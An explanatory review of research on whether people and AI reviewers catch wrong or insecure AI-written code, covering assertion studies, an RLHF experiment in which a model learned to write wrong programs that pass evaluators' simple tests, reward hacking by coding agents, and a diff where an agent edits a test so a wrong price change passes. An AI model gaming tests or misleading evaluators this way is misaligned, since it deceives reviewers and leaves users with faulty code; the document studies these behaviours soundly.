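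Programmers might not do as badly with ordinary unit tests. A postcondition covers every input, so the reader has to think of an input that breaks it, whereas a unit test supplies the input and the reader only has to work out the result, as with the "Hello_world" test that everyone in the TiCoder study rejected. The postcondition experiment also used only functions for which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had produced both a right and a wrong postcondition. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be just as hard to spot.

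The participants in these experiments knew the code was right, so any conflict between the code and an assertion meant that the assertion was wrong. Programmers with bundled tests don't have that advantage. If the bundled code and tests are based on the same misreading of the request, comparing them would only make the assertion look more convincing.

Participants also judged the assertions without seeing any of them pass or fail. Running `common` on a list with repeated numbers would have exposed its wrong assertion, so the 49% doesn't measure how many wrong assertions would remain in a project where developers run their tests. Seeing an assertion pass could also make people more willing to accept it, but the experiment can't measure that effect.

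Jahangirova and colleagues tested OASIs, a tool designed to show people the inputs they fail to think of. It searches for an input on which an assertion rejects the program's behaviour, or for a small change to the program that the assertion fails to detect. They asked 29 people to repair two faulty assertions and told them what kind of problem each one had. The first assertion rejected correct behaviour, and all 15 people with the tool fully corrected it, compared with six of the 14 without it. The second assertion missed faults, and five people with the tool fully corrected it, compared with none without it.

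People with OASIs also knew when to stop, because the tool reported when it could find no more problems. But OASIs searches for conflicts between the assertion and the program as written, so it can't find a mistake that both contain. In that case, a report of no problems could give the programmer another reason to trust a wrong test.

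## Checkers who write their own tests against a model trained to pass simple ones

People who write their own tests work out the expected results themselves, but they can still choose inputs that miss the fault. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to pass the kind of simple tests people tend to write, then asked people to check its programs. The checkers accepted 48% of the trained model's wrong programs, compared with 30% for the model before this training, even though they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

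The model had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), making it far smaller than today's leading assistants. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can lead a model to write wrong code that passes people's tests than of how often current assistants write such code.

### A reward based on people's testing habits

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, and developers usually use those ratings to train a second model to predict how people would rate an output. They then train the language model to produce more outputs that the second model rates highly.

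Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train such a second model, so they based the reward on how people check programs. In a pilot study, people often relied on simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 if it didn't. They counted a problem's tests as simplest if the most sample programs passed them before this training. The problems and tests came from APPS, a public collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

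One APPS problem is about a cinema where tickets cost 25 rubles. Each person in the queue has a single 25, 50 or 100-ruble bill, and the clerk starts with no money. The program has to decide whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and give each person the right change. Here is a wrong answer, made up for illustration:

```python
def can_sell(bills):
    cash = 0
    for bill in bills:
        if cash < bill - 25:
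            return "NO"
        cash += 25
    return "YES"
```

This function tracks how much money the clerk has, but not which bills. It is correct for every queue of one or two people but wrong for [25, 50, 50]. The clerk gives the first person's 25 to the second person as change and is left with one 50-ruble bill, so the third person can't get 25 back. The function still returns "YES" because the clerk has 50 rubles.

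Someone who tries only [50] and [25, 50] will see two correct results. If those were also the two simplest tests in APPS, the function would earn the same full reward as a correct program.

The substitute matched people's judgements fairly well. Wen and colleagues compared the reward with the verdicts of the people in their main study and found a correlation of 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. People's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with correctness, so two simple tests predicted whether people would accept a program better than its correctness did.

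### More approvals, but hardly any more correct programs

The researchers first trained an existing model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, to imitate the reference solutions in APPS. They then trained it further with the two-test reward, and compared the programs it wrote for 250 problems before and after this second stage.

The ten evaluators were students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. They didn't know which version of the model had produced each program, and nobody saw the same problem twice. A program counted as correct only if it passed every APPS test for its problem.

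| | Before training with the two-test reward | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time spent on each program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely increased. To make the false acceptance rates comparable, Wen and colleagues calculated them only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after the training. Judging by their sampling method, there were about 100 such problems.

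The figures suggest that evaluators approved more programs because they became worse at spotting wrong ones, not because they became more lenient in general. The approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. Since approving a wrong program raises the error rate and approving a correct one lowers it, these increases would mean that practically all of the additional approvals were of wrong programs, if correctness had stayed exactly the same. More lenient evaluators would have approved more of the correct programs too. Evaluators caught 52.1% of the wrong programs instead of 70.4% while rejecting about the same share of correct ones, so their sensitivity in signal detection terms, d', fell by about 0.5.

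Complacency is also an unlikely explanation, since evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after the model's training and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. But they used at least nine of their ten minutes on average in both conditions, so the time limit probably affected the results. With an hour per program, they might have found many of the faults they missed.

Evaluators also rated their confidence. After the model's training, they labelled more of the wrong programs as correct, but mostly with 75% confidence rather than 100%. The payments make these ratings hard to interpret. A correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. Someone guessing at random would average $5 by claiming to be certain and $3 by claiming to be 75% sure. Evaluators often chose 75% anyway, which suggests that they had real doubts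 about programs they accepted. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as probabilities, so the ratings can't show whether anyone was well calibrated.

### Why people's tests missed the faults

Before the training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, Wen and colleagues found wrong programs that passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, none of which the model had seen during training. Learning to pass two simple tests from APPS also helped its programs pass simple tests that people wrote later.

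The wrong programs had also become harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts, and more complicated branching. In one example, the earlier version of the model put the program's main check in a separate function, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The later version used nested loops and if statements. Evaluators struggled to follow this program, so they put more effort into testing it, but it passed all their tests. In the larger experiment on code revisions, people also accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

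Evaluators also lost a useful shortcut. They often looked first for code that might crash on an unusual input, for instance by reading past the end of a list. In the cinema problem, they rejected the earlier program because it read the bills of the previous two people without checking that there were two. The later program was also wrong, but it didn't have this obvious weakness, and it passed all five tests an evaluator wrote.

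These changes relate to the condition under which tests reduce accepted errors. Let s be the share of wrong programs that pass the evaluator's own tests, and m1 the share of those passing programs that the evaluator accepts. If evaluators reject every program that fails one of their tests, the false acceptance rate is s × m1. Wen and colleagues don't report s or m1, but the false acceptance rate after the training was 47.9%, so s must have been at least that high.

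If evaluators always accepted 80% of the wrong programs that passed their tests (m1), the share of wrong programs that passed (s) would have risen from 37% to 60%. But harder code could also have raised m1. If s rose only to 50%, for example, a rise in m1 from 80% to 96% would give the same result. The experiment can't separate these effects, and no group judged the programs without running tests. It therefore shows that people's tests became less useful, but not whether people would have done better or worse without them.

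On one APPS problem in the paper, the later model's program passed 26.8% of the tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%. Other examples vary in both directions, with 44.7% against 34.2% on one problem and 32.6% against 58.1% on another. Although the first pair of figures might suggest otherwise, the training didn't halve the model's performance on the full set of tests.

### Training on all the tests

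Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that earned the reward only if its program passed all the APPS tests for the problem. People evaluated its programs on 160 of the 250 problems. The programs were correct more often than before the training, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the two-test reward. Evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated.

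This comparison makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning by itself taught the model to mislead people. The difference came from rewarding programs for passing only the simplest tests. A developer can avoid much of the problem by training on thorough tests, but someone has to write them first. Unlike the evaluators, the people who wrote the APPS tests had no time limit, and they wrote far more tests per problem.

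Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally. In earlier research, a similar method had almost perfectly distinguished the faulty programs of a model trained to write faulty code when its input contained a certain trigger. The method did little better than guessing on the programs in this experiment.

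### Was the effect unintended?

The paper describes its training as standard practice and the misleading programs as an unintended result. That claim has drawn more criticism than the evaluators' results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, argue that bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They accept that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect would be in ordinary training.

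Most of Chandna and colleagues' evidence concerns another part of the paper, in which people judged answers to questions about long stories. The reward system wasn't given the stories, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, and about 87% of the time this wasn't enough to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues gave the full stories to both, switched to a newer model and changed the prompts. The share of correct answers then rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, the reward had risen while accuracy fell. The newer model and prompts alone prevented this, but accuracy hardly improved without the full stories.

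Chandna and colleagues had fewer objections to the programming experiment. The training software cut off the task description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). The limit might have led the model to write denser code, and the missing instructions might have led it to add code for cases the full description ruled out. Either could help explain why the programs were hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the study with human evaluators for either task.

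The version trained on all the tests is some evidence against this explanation. It probably had the same length limits, and if so, the limits alone can't explain why the two-test version misled people so much more. The limits could still have made the effect larger, since a model that can't read the whole task has more to gain from writing a program that passes only simple tests.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they designed the rewards to be flawed to study what happens when supervision is imperfect. They call their setup a model organism, meaning a model built to reproduce a problem so that researchers can study it. They still consider the result unintended, because they never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They also point out that several popular training tools cut off long inputs. But they concede that intention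 is a matter of degree and that people could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another posting of the critique, objected that the original paper had presented its setup as natural and that other researchers had cited it on that basis. The objection is fair, because the paper contrasts its method with earlier work that used rewards "designed to be hacked", and readers could easily conclude that its own rewards were typical of what developers use.

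For the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues studied how people test programs and, as they openly reported, rewarded a model for passing similar tests. Because they chose this reward deliberately, the result doesn't show that every model trained with human feedback learns to write code that gets past people's tests. But their intentions don't change the finding about the evaluators, whose tests caught fewer of the model's mistakes even though they did as much checking as before.

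The small number of evaluators is a more serious limitation for that result. Nine of the ten made more errors after the training, and a test of the average change gave p = 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Another test uses only whether each person got better or worse. If both were equally likely, at least nine of the ten would change in the same direction about 2% of the time. The direction of the effect is therefore reasonably well supported, but its size is uncertain.

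Wen and colleagues started with 20 evaluators and removed those who cheated or tested carelessly during a training phase. Less careful people might have done worse with both versions of the model.

### Newer models and wrong code that passes

Coding agents often work on projects that already have tests, which they can run as they go. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied how much passing such tests reveals about an agent's work. They gave agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, each checking one feature on its own. They then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, as a real user would. For example, a text editor might pass separate tests for renaming and saving a file but fail when someone renames a file and then saves it.

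Every leading agent passed essentially all the visible tests, but their programs failed some of the hidden ones. Smaller models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden results. Almost every wrong program passes the visible tests, so s is close to 1 for them, and a person who reran them would learn almost nothing about which programs were wrong.

Some of these failures come from reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward or passes a test without doing the intended task. The evidence is mixed on whether this is becoming more common. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports cases in all three commercial coding agents it tested, far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, newer models did it less often, but the researchers couldn't rule out that these models now do it on harder tasks instead.

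*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found the opposite trend on five collections of agent tasks. Confirmed violations generally became more common with successive models, up to the releases just before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers didn't give every model the same access to the internet or to a project's past changes, where an agent might find the solution, so some of the increase could come from some models having more opportunity for violations.

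Faulty code that passes its tests is also common in work on real projects. SWE-bench Verified contains problems reported on GitHub and tests to check whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) solves each one. SWE-ABS has stronger tests for many of the same problems. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that, of 39 agents' patches that pass the original tests, 18.6% fail the stronger ones. This is the share of passing patches that are wrong, so it isn't an estimate of s.

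Shen and colleagues asked three AI models to review 90 patches that had passed the original tests, 55 of which the researchers counted as wrong. The models could read the code and run their own tests, like the students in Wen's experiment. Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort. Across all reviews, the models accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. That gives a d' of about 1.2 and a criterion of about 0.8, so the models could partly tell wrong patches from correct ones but strongly favoured accepting.

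More effort lowered the false acceptance rate, but the best result, from Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, was still 45%. This may overstate how often the reviewers were wrong. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the reported problem might not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks, so accepting some of them could be reasonable. The reviewers were AI models, and a person might notice different faults.

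Better test evidence can help AI reviewers considerably. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied patches that look plausible but leave out something the task requires. An agent's confident summary and long record of its work can hide such an omission. When the researchers gave AI reviewers organised but unchecked evidence, the reviewers caught more faulty patches but also rejected more correct ones. With results from the official tests, five of six reviewers improved on both counts. Those tests also determined which patches counted as correct, so this improvement is the most that could be expected from test results. Guo and colleagues note that developers don't normally have such tests.

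The closest study with human reviewers is *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the research organisation METR. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three projects. Most of the patches had passed the SWE-bench tests. The models that wrote them ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, but not who or what had written them.

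The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written patches that the projects had accepted. Some objections were about style, but others were that the patch failed to solve the problem or broke other code. These experienced maintainers knew the patches had passed their tests. They might have been even stricter without this information, but METR had no group that reviewed patches without it.

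The study also can't show how many faults the maintainers missed, because METR didn't run stronger tests on the patches the maintainers approved. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, so SWE-ABS may already have suitable tests for many of them. Running those tests on the approved patches would give an estimate of how often maintainers accept wrong code that passes its tests.

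## Insecure code and overconfidence

A program can pass all its tests and still be easy to attack, because most tests check only what it does with ordinary inputs. Several experiments have compared the security of code written with and without an assistant, and in most of them participants also rated how secure they thought their code was. The results conflict on whether assistants make code less secure, but in every experiment that included these ratings, many participants thought their insecure code was secure. None of the experiments compared people who had tests with people who didn't, so their evidence about tests is only indirect.

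### A database query that passes its test

This Python function adds a student to a database. It joins pieces of text into an SQL command for the database:

```python
import sqlite3

def add_student(db, name, age):
    db.execute("INSERT INTO students (name, age) VALUES ('"
               + name + "', " + str(age) + ")")

def test_add_student():
    db = sqlite3.connect(":memory:")
    db.execute("CREATE TABLE students (name TEXT, age INTEGER)")
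    add_student(db, "Alice", 20)
    assert db.execute("SELECT * FROM students").fetchall() == [("Alice", 20)]
```

The test passes. But nothing stops a user from entering part of a command instead of a name. If someone gives their name as `Eve', 99), ('Mallory` and their age as 20, the database receives this:

```sql
INSERT INTO students (name, age) VALUES ('Eve', 99), ('Mallory', 20)
```

The function now adds two students instead of one. This attack, called SQL injection, can also let an attacker read or delete data, depending on the query and the database. The usual defence is to write question marks in the command and pass the name and age separately, so the database never treats those values as part of the command. A function written that way passes the same test.

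An ordinary test could expose the flaw by luck if it used a name like "O'Brien", because the apostrophe would end the name early and cause an error. Testing for injection deliberately means supplying a hostile name and asserting that the database stores it as the name of one student, which only a programmer who already knows about the danger would do.

Almost every function with this flaw passes ordinary tests, so s, the share of wrong programs that pass, is close to 1. A pass is good evidence that the function can add Alice but almost no evidence that it is secure. A programmer could easily take the pass as a sign that the function is sound in general.

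### Security and confidence with an early assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people five security-related tasks, including one much like the example above. Thirty-three had an assistant based on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, a model older than ChatGPT, and 14 had none. Everyone could search the web and run their code, and had up to two hours in total. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals.

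| Task | Secure: assistant / none | Insecure: assistant / none |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% / 43% | 52% / 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% / 21% | 0% / 0% |
| Open files from one directory only (Python) | 12% / 29% | 73% / 50% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% / 50% | 36% / 21% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% / 14% | 33% / 43% |

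The other answers were partly secure, didn't run or were impossible to judge. On the first four tasks, people with the assistant gave fewer secure answers. The assistant often suggested code that worked but had a security flaw. For the directory task, it typically checked that a file's path began with "/safedir", but a path such as "/safedir/../secrets" passes that check and leads outside the directory. For the database task, it often built the query by joining strings, which can allow SQL injection.

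The size of the difference on the database task is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. In its detailed results, which the table above uses, three of the 14 people without the assistant wrote a query open to injection. The paper's text gives 7%, which would be one person, and reports p = 0.041 for the difference between the groups. That p-value is consistent with one person having written such a query. If three had, it would be about 0.3.

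The overall evidence is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.056. When they analyzed each task separately in the same way, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants rated how strongly they agreed with the statement "I think I solved this task securely". On all five tasks, people with the assistant gave higher ratings on average. Among participants whose encryption was insecure, the average was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. But apparently only two people without the assistant wrote insecure encryption, so that comparison means little by itself, and the higher averages across all the tasks are better evidence.

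In the assistant group, 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced, while insecure answers ranged from near copies to heavily edited code. People who had never taken a security class copied 25% of the assistant's outputs on the database task, compared with 7% for those who had. People who supplied the first line of a function, or asked for small helper functions, tended to get more secure results than those who kept feeding the assistant its own previous output.

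Some participants also adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the assistant's output is. On the encryption task, 20% of people who adjusted it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who didn't. The setting might affect security directly, but people who experiment with settings may also be more skilled or more careful. Only about 1% of all requests to the assistant mentioned security.

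Two participants tested code from the assistant and still missed security flaws. One asked for a function to sign messages, added a missing import, wrote tests for correctness and submitted the code once it passed, although it used an insecure library. The other tested the number-formatting function but didn't find that it reserved too little memory and failed on very large numbers. Perry and colleagues don't report how many participants wrote tests or whether those who did were more confident, so these cases show only that developers can miss such flaws even when they test.

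### A smaller difference in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller difference. They asked 58 students to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are common and often dangerous. Half had an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Everyone had two weeks and a set of basic functional tests to run on their code.

The researchers checked every function by hand and counted severe weaknesses, those on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous kinds. Among functions that compiled, they could rule out that the assisted group had over 10% more severe weaknesses per line of code than the other group (p = 0.04). Among functions that passed the tests, they couldn't quite rule this out (p = 0.06), although the assisted group averaged fewer severe weaknesses per line.

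The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Perry and colleagues also included a C task, the only one of their tasks where the assistant didn't seem to make security worse. Their other tasks often depended on choosing a safe library or using one safely, and the assistant tended to suggest unsafe options. In C, students made the same kinds of memory error with or without help. The assisted students wrote about 60% of their code themselves and introduced 63% of its weaknesses, so the assistant's code was about as faulty as theirs.

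Most participants in both experiments were students, so who took part doesn't easily explain the difference in results. But Sandoval's participants had two weeks for one project, while Perry's had two hours for several unrelated tasks and may have been more willing to accept any code that worked.

The studies also measured outcomes differently. Perry and colleagues classified each answer as a whole, whereas Sandoval and colleagues mainly counted weaknesses per line. The assisted students wrote more code and completed more functions, so their code could contain more weaknesses in total without having more per line. Summed across functions, the assisted group's compiled code had 443 severe weaknesses and the unassisted group's had 306. This difference matters less if the unassisted group would eventually have written the missing functions with similar faults.

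Sandoval's results also show how little passing functional tests can reveal about security. Across both groups, the 216 functions that passed the basic tests had an average of 2.1 severe weaknesses each, compared with 1.6 for the 179 that compiled but failed. (The paper's own totals don't match its results for individual functions, but they too show no advantage for functions that passed.) For seven of the 11 functions, the versions that passed had more severe weaknesses on average than those that failed, so the overall difference isn't just because the functions that were easier to get working were more dangerous.

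One student submitted the assistant's suggestion for a function that writes an item's details into a memory buffer of limited size. The code passed the basic tests but never checked the length of the item's name, so a long enough name would overwrite other memory. As with the database query, the tests didn't include the kind of input that causes the failure.

### Professional developers and newer assistants

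More recent experiments have found less evidence that assistants make code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork to build part of a web application in Python. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third the paid version and a third no AI. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security and scored each working solution on five points, such as safe password storage.

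The average scores were 1.8 out of 5 without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini, and the differences were not statistically significant. SQL injection was possible in 21% of the solutions written without AI, 7% of those written with free Gemini and 14% of those written with paid Gemini. One participant corrected a query by using a question-mark placeholder on Gemini's advice. The assistant in Perry's study had often encouraged queries without placeholders, so the effect of AI on SQL injection probably depends a good deal on the assistant.

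All three groups rated the security of their work highly, at between 5.2 and 5.5 on average (apparently out of 7), even though the typical solution earned only about two of the five points. Gemini users were barely more confident than the others.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 professional developers working with security interfaces, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as encrypting a connection. Each developer did one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without AI. One task was to connect securely to a server, and the other was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The researchers told the developers beforehand that their work would be assessed for both correctness and security.

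| | With Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Connection task: working solutions | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Connection task: average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Gmail task: working solutions | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Fully secure solutions, both tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Agreed that they had solved the task securely | 31 of 44 | 31 of 44 |
| Disagreed | 3 of 44 | 8 of 44 |

Copilot made a large difference to whether the Gmail program worked (p = 0.007), but hardly any to its security. On the connection task, 18 people with Copilot and 19 without it allowed outdated security protocols or didn't specify a version. Nobody checked that the certificate belonged to the server they were trying to reach. A functional test wouldn't reveal this, because the program connects normally when the real server answers. A test would have to present a valid certificate for a different server and check that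 the program refuses to connect.

Fewer people recognised their code as insecure after using Copilot, but the difference was not significant. Over half of those who did the Gmail task without AI never got their program working, which may have made some of them doubt its security too. In each condition, the same number of people believed they had succeeded, so this experiment gives little evidence that Copilot caused their overconfidence.

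Only two developers deliberately brought up security in their requests to Copilot. One asked it to review the Gmail code, received several recommendations and stopped without acting on them. The other asked it to check the connection code again, and Copilot replaced a setting that would have accepted any certificate.

Afterwards, Mousavi and colleagues added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot then corrected 13 of the 14 outdated or unspecified protocols and 42% of the missing server checks, but it overlooked several flaws in the Gmail code. These developers used a version of Copilot based on GPT-4o, and newer models may do better.

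### Distrust that didn't change behaviour

Warning programmers that an assistant can write insecure code may not be enough to make them check it. In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 61 students in an undergraduate security class, 51 of whom had already taken other security coursework. Thirty-one of the students said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, and 11 said they trusted it.

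The students then did two Python tasks with an assistant that the researchers had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. For encryption, it suggested ECB, a method that turns identical blocks of text into identical encrypted blocks and so leaves patterns visible. For running system commands, it suggested a setting that can let an attacker add their own commands. The instructions didn't mention security, and students could change or reject the suggestions.

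On the encryption task, 58 of the 61 students submitted insecure code, including 28 of the 31 who had expressed distrust. The other three avoided ECB, an insecure encryption mode. Two of them had asked for a safer method by name, and the third replaced the suggested one. On the other task, 60 students submitted insecure code.

Nearly all the students had studied security, so they may have known enough to recognize the problems but not thought to look for them. The usual functional test for encryption wouldn't have prompted them to look, because it checks only that decrypting an encrypted message restores the original, and ECB passes. But the study had no group working without the assistant, so it doesn't show how many students would have made the same mistakes unaided. The count for the command task may also overstate the harm, because the command setting is dangerous only if untrusted input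 can reach the command.

The students who answered a second survey after receiving a report on the flaws in their code were more distrustful. This alone is weak evidence that they would write safer code, because distrust had changed their behaviour so little the first time.

### From trust in assistants to trust in tests

Some of these results suggest that people could rely too much on passing tests. Two of Perry's participants stopped checking after testing for correctness. Two of Park's students said they trusted the security of AI-generated code because it worked, and people could easily draw the same conclusion from a passing functional test. In Mousavi's experiment, every program for the connection task worked and none was fully secure, yet 31 of the 44 developers thought theirs was.

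The mistake can also be common. In Perry's detailed results for the database task, 12 of the 26 solutions that worked and were clear enough to judge for security were open to injection. All 26 would pass an ordinary test that adds a student and looks for the new entry, so someone who saw only that result would have no reason to prefer the 14 safe ones.

Assistants may make such mistakes more likely by changing when people think about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which drew on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, found that engineers shift their attention to security from writing code to reviewing it. Reviewers who didn't make the original choices have to rely more on the available evidence, and passing tests are often the most visible evidence.

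There is also evidence that developers' confidence in correctness doesn't simply carry over to security. Jost's participants rated their code's correctness between 6.3 and 6.8, well above its security, so they didn't treat the two as the same. Only two of Park's 61 students said they trusted the code's security because it worked. In the experiments by Jost and Mousavi, people were also overconfident without AI, much as programmers in the assertion study were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Some of the overconfidence may come from not knowing which attacks to consider.

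The comparative experiments varied access to an assistant, which is the main obstacle to drawing conclusions about tests. An assistant changes the code, how long it takes to write and how much of it the programmer understands, and any of these could affect confidence. Adding a passing test to finished code changes only the evidence about that code. So even if the assistant in Perry's study made people overconfident, a passing test might not have the same effect.

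None of these studies reports giving participants security tests. The students in Sandoval's study had functional tests, but both groups had the same ones, so the experiment can't show whether having tests made anyone less careful. In the other studies, researchers checked for security flaws only after participants had submitted their code.

In a direct experiment, people would see the same secure and insecure programs with no tests, with passing functional tests, or with both functional and security tests, and would judge correctness and security separately. If people accepted more of the insecure programs after seeing only functional tests pass, that would be evidence of overtrust. The group with security tests would show whether people notice missing security tests, and whether one failed attack makes them too confident that a program can withstand others.

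## Reviewing pull requests written by AI agents

Professional developers often review AI-written code as a pull request, a proposed change that waits until someone merges it into the shared code base. On platforms such as GitHub, reviewers can see which lines the change adds and removes, and can comment, ask for revisions, approve the request or close it. Many projects also use continuous integration, in which a server runs the project's tests on every request and shows the result beside the code.

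A pass means less if the same request changed the tests. Suppose a shop delivers free of charge on orders of 50 euros or more. An agent reorganises the delivery code and submits this change, with a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before each new one:

```diff
 def delivery_fee(total):
-    return 0 if total >= 50 else 4
+    return 0 if total > 50 else 4

 def test_delivery_fee():
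-    assert delivery_fee(50) == 0
+    assert delivery_fee(50) == 4
```

The new function charges 4 euros for an order of exactly 50. The old test would have failed, but the agent also changed the expected result, so the automated tests pass. The pull request shows this change, but a reviewer has to read the test and ask why reorganising the code should change a price. A reviewer who reads the tests first might be more likely to notice, since Spadini's reviewers found more of the defects in tests when they did so.

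Some developers of coding agents show reviewers that the tests passed, to reassure them. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent that repairs code after a test fails. Its patch reaches a reviewer only if the failing test now passes, a language model judges the patch reasonable and continuous integration succeeds. The request includes the passing results to increase the reviewer's confidence. Any wrong patch that reaches reviewers has already passed its tests, so the results help only if they make reviewers better at finding the remaining faults.

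### What reviewers say they do

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78.2% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about requests from human developers and requests written mainly by AI. Initially, 64.9% of respondents trusted the code in AI-authored requests less than the code in human-authored ones, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored code more.

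| Share of respondents | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Have high or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
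| Block approval if they can't verify part of the change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents said they used tests more when checking AI-authored code, but were less willing to approve it on the basis of tests. Forty-four people chose tests as their main reason to approve human-authored pull requests but their own reasoning for AI-authored ones, while only six did the reverse. Rahman and colleagues explain that tests can help a reviewer investigate a change without being enough reason to approve it. In the delivery example, a reviewer might open the test to see which amounts it covers, then work out the fee for 50 euros themselves.

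The survey asked about tests that cover the risky behaviour, apparently without specifying who wrote them. The figure for AI-authored requests may be lower because developers distrust tests written by the agent, or because they trust the whole request less. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-authored requests are harder to approve, 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, including tests. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." More people (64) said that AI-written changes miss project context, such as unwritten business rules.

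When asked how they check difficult logic in AI-authored pull requests, 15.0% of respondents included "trusting the output if tests pass" among their methods. For human-authored requests, the matching option was trusting the author's reasoning, which 52.6% selected. That option didn't mention tests, so the gap doesn't show that people trust passing tests less when an AI wrote the code. The true share may be higher than 15.0%, since few reviewers would want to admit to this habit.

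All these answers are self-reported. The questionnaire put human and AI authors side by side, which may have encouraged people to describe themselves as stricter with AI. The researchers found nearly 3,900 email addresses and advertised on LinkedIn, so the 239 people who took part may have had stronger views than most. Stated distrust doesn't always affect decisions. Nearly all of Park's distrustful students submitted insecure code, and in Singh's experiment, an AI label had no clear effect on whether people accepted a revision.

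### What the records show

Public pull request records contain much less evidence of human checking than the survey might suggest. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 20,621 had no recorded review, 7,625 had reviews only from AI agents, 1,316 had reviews only from people, and 4,034 had reviews from both. People therefore left a recorded review on 5,350 requests, or 15.9% of the total.

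A pull request without comments may still have been reviewed, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, points out that many agent-written requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project. That developer may also have read and run the code before opening the request.

Merge times are also hard to interpret. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of the merged agent-written pull requests in its sample were merged within six minutes of being created. The share was 80% among those with no review or comment, while those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Six minutes is too short to study a substantial change properly, but it may be enough for a small correction, and the person who merged the request may already have known the code.

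Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written requests in the same projects. The table shows who left recorded reviews.

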